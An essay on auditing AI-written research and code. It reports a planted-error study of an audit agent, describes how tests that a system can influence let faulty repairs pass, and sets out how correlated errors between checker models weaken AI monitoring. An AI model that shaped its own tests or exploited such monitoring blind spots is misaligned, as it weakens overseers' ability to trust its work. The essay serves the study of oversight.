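Tests suit work that software can repeat. Research is harder to test this way, because a paper may contain hundreds of claims that depend on decisions made days earlier. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does computational research and saves a checkpoint at every step, with the agents' conversations, results and code. A separate *audit agent* can search these records. A scientist can ask it why the system ran an analysis or where a number came from, and then open the files it cites.

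Queen and colleagues tested whether this helps people find errors in an AI-written paper on predicting the effects of protein mutations. They used language models to propose 75 false alterations, removed duplicates and any that seemed too easy or nearly impossible to find, and inserted the remaining 36 into the paper. Eight machine-learning researchers then each had an hour, which they timed themselves, to list the paper's errors. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the checkpoints and the audit agent, which could read the records but not rerun the research.

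GPT-5.6-Sol compared each reported finding with the list of planted errors, without being shown which group the finding came from. A finding counted only if it identified the specific altered claim. The model ran the comparison five times and gave the same answer each time for 53 of the 54 findings. The researchers settled two doubtful cases by hand.

| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and auditor |
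|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Share that matched | 4.8% | 42.4% |
| Planted errors found per person, of 36 | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The paper's two headline ratios come from this table. People with the auditor found "14x more valid errors" (3.50 ÷ 0.25), and the share of their findings that matched a planted error was about nine times as high (42.4 ÷ 4.8). Both ratios depend on the comparison group's single match among 21 findings. With two matches, the ratios would have been 7 and about 4.5.

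"Valid" is also too strong a word for what the researchers counted, because an AI-written paper may well contain mistakes that nobody planted. The group without the auditor reported 20 other findings and the group with it reported 19, but the study doesn't establish how many were real errors.

The difference between 14 matches and one is still large enough that the auditor and records probably helped, but people who had them found fewer than 10% of the planted errors in an hour.

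### What the comparison can't separate

The comparison group did not have the checkpoints, and Queen and colleagues told its members not to use chatbots, coding agents or editors with AI features, though they could search the code by keyword. The other group's advantage could therefore have come from the records, from having any capable AI to read thousands of lines of code, or from the way the audit agent works with the checkpoints. Some of the planted errors may also have contradicted only the agents' logs, in which case the comparison group could not have confirmed them.

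Two more groups would help a lot. One would get the checkpoints without AI, and the other would get an ordinary coding agent with only the paper and code. The second group would work more like reviewers do today and might do nearly as well.

An experiment without human participants gives some evidence that the records matter. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars, falsified 25, and asked an AI auditor to judge each one. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of claims it called false that really were, and has a maximum of 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with the checkpoints and 0.268 with the report alone. The second score is low partly because the auditor could answer "uncertain"; calling every claim false would have scored 0.67. Still, an auditor can't do much without the records, and many have to work without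 them. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), standard templates for AI judges leave no room for the instructions the judged system was meant to follow or the tools it called.

The auditor was nearly perfect alone, yet people using one found surprisingly few errors, perhaps because the tasks were very different. The auditor working alone had to give a verdict on each of 50 listed claims, while the people had a whole paper and had to decide what to ask about. If they never asked about a claim, the auditor's ability to check it may not have helped them. They might have done better by telling the auditor to go through the paper one claim at a time.

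Small changes in instructions can affect how many errors AI reviewers catch. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models caught only a small fraction of 145 errors planted in papers, and adding one sentence that told them to verify roughly doubled the number they caught.

Reviewers also benefit from being able to argue with the auditor. One participant doubted a statistical error that the auditor had reported and pointed to a figure in the paper. The auditor then acknowledged that it had confused two quantities and withdrew the claim. A static list of AI-written criticisms wouldn't have allowed this exchange. But a reviewer who is wrong might also talk an auditor out of a correct criticism, and the study doesn't measure how often that happens.

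### When the checker makes the same mistake

The planted errors were fairly easy to catch in one respect, because the researchers inserted them after the research was finished. The checkpoints still contained the truth, so the auditor only had to notice that the paper didn't match them. A mistake that the system made during the research is harder to catch, because the paper and the records will match.

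DiscoveryAgent made a mistake of this kind in a genetics project. To identify *paralogs*, genes that descend from a common ancestral gene, it grouped genes whose names began with the same letters. This put all genes starting with "CD" into one family, which makes no biological sense. A later audit exposed the mistake, so an auditor can help find mistakes in the records themselves. But a computational biologist was directing the project, and nobody knows how many similar mistakes went unnoticed.

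Tests can inherit mistakes more directly. For *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five language models and had models write tests to expose the faults. Tests written from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests the model wrote after the faulty code. Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to expose. The rates probably differ because a model that has seen the code tends to assume the code's behavior is correct. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help.

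Yi and colleagues found a similar result when their tool sent a faulty change back for repair. When the tests stayed fixed during the repair, 9% of the repaired versions the tool accepted broke something that used to work, compared with 24% when the tool rewrote the tests after seeing each new version. Tests should therefore come from the requirements or from earlier behavior, and the system under review shouldn't be able to influence them. But earlier behavior can also be wrong. When the researchers recorded faulty outputs as correct, the resulting tests blocked 31% of the proper fixes. A rule for discarding bad tests cut this to 8%, but it relied on knowing the right answer, which an overseer often won't know.

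Using a different company's model as the checker is an obvious remedy, and it helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

- Share accepted by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

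Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues found for two models from the same family, 9.8% would. With a correlation of 0.26, the average for models from different families, 8.2% would. Lowering the share of false claims each model accepts to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would help more, reducing the figure to 6.8%.

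The measured benefit was smaller still. Across 15 models, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. These figures come from a simple classifier that reads each model's internal activity. With another classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The models were judging fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model checks another's work.

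Adding more checkers doesn't solve this. Under the formula in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), *n* auditors with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.36, ten auditors are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones.

Other results are more favorable to mixing models. Yi and colleagues tried 25 pairings of five agents with five test writers, and every agent did worst when its own model wrote the tests. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on material with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that produced the material caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together caught 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest of the other models did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the second model may have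 helped because it was a better reviewer. Song also couldn't verify the original model's review records, so this result deserves less weight.

Human reviewers may stop being an independent check once they have read what the AI found. In an experiment on reviewing code, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that people given an automated review mostly looked at the places it had commented on. Different reviewers also found a narrower range of problems. The paper recommends inspecting the code before reading the automated review, which wouldn't save time but might catch more. The same order could work with an audit agent if reviewers wrote down their doubts about a paper before asking the agent anything.
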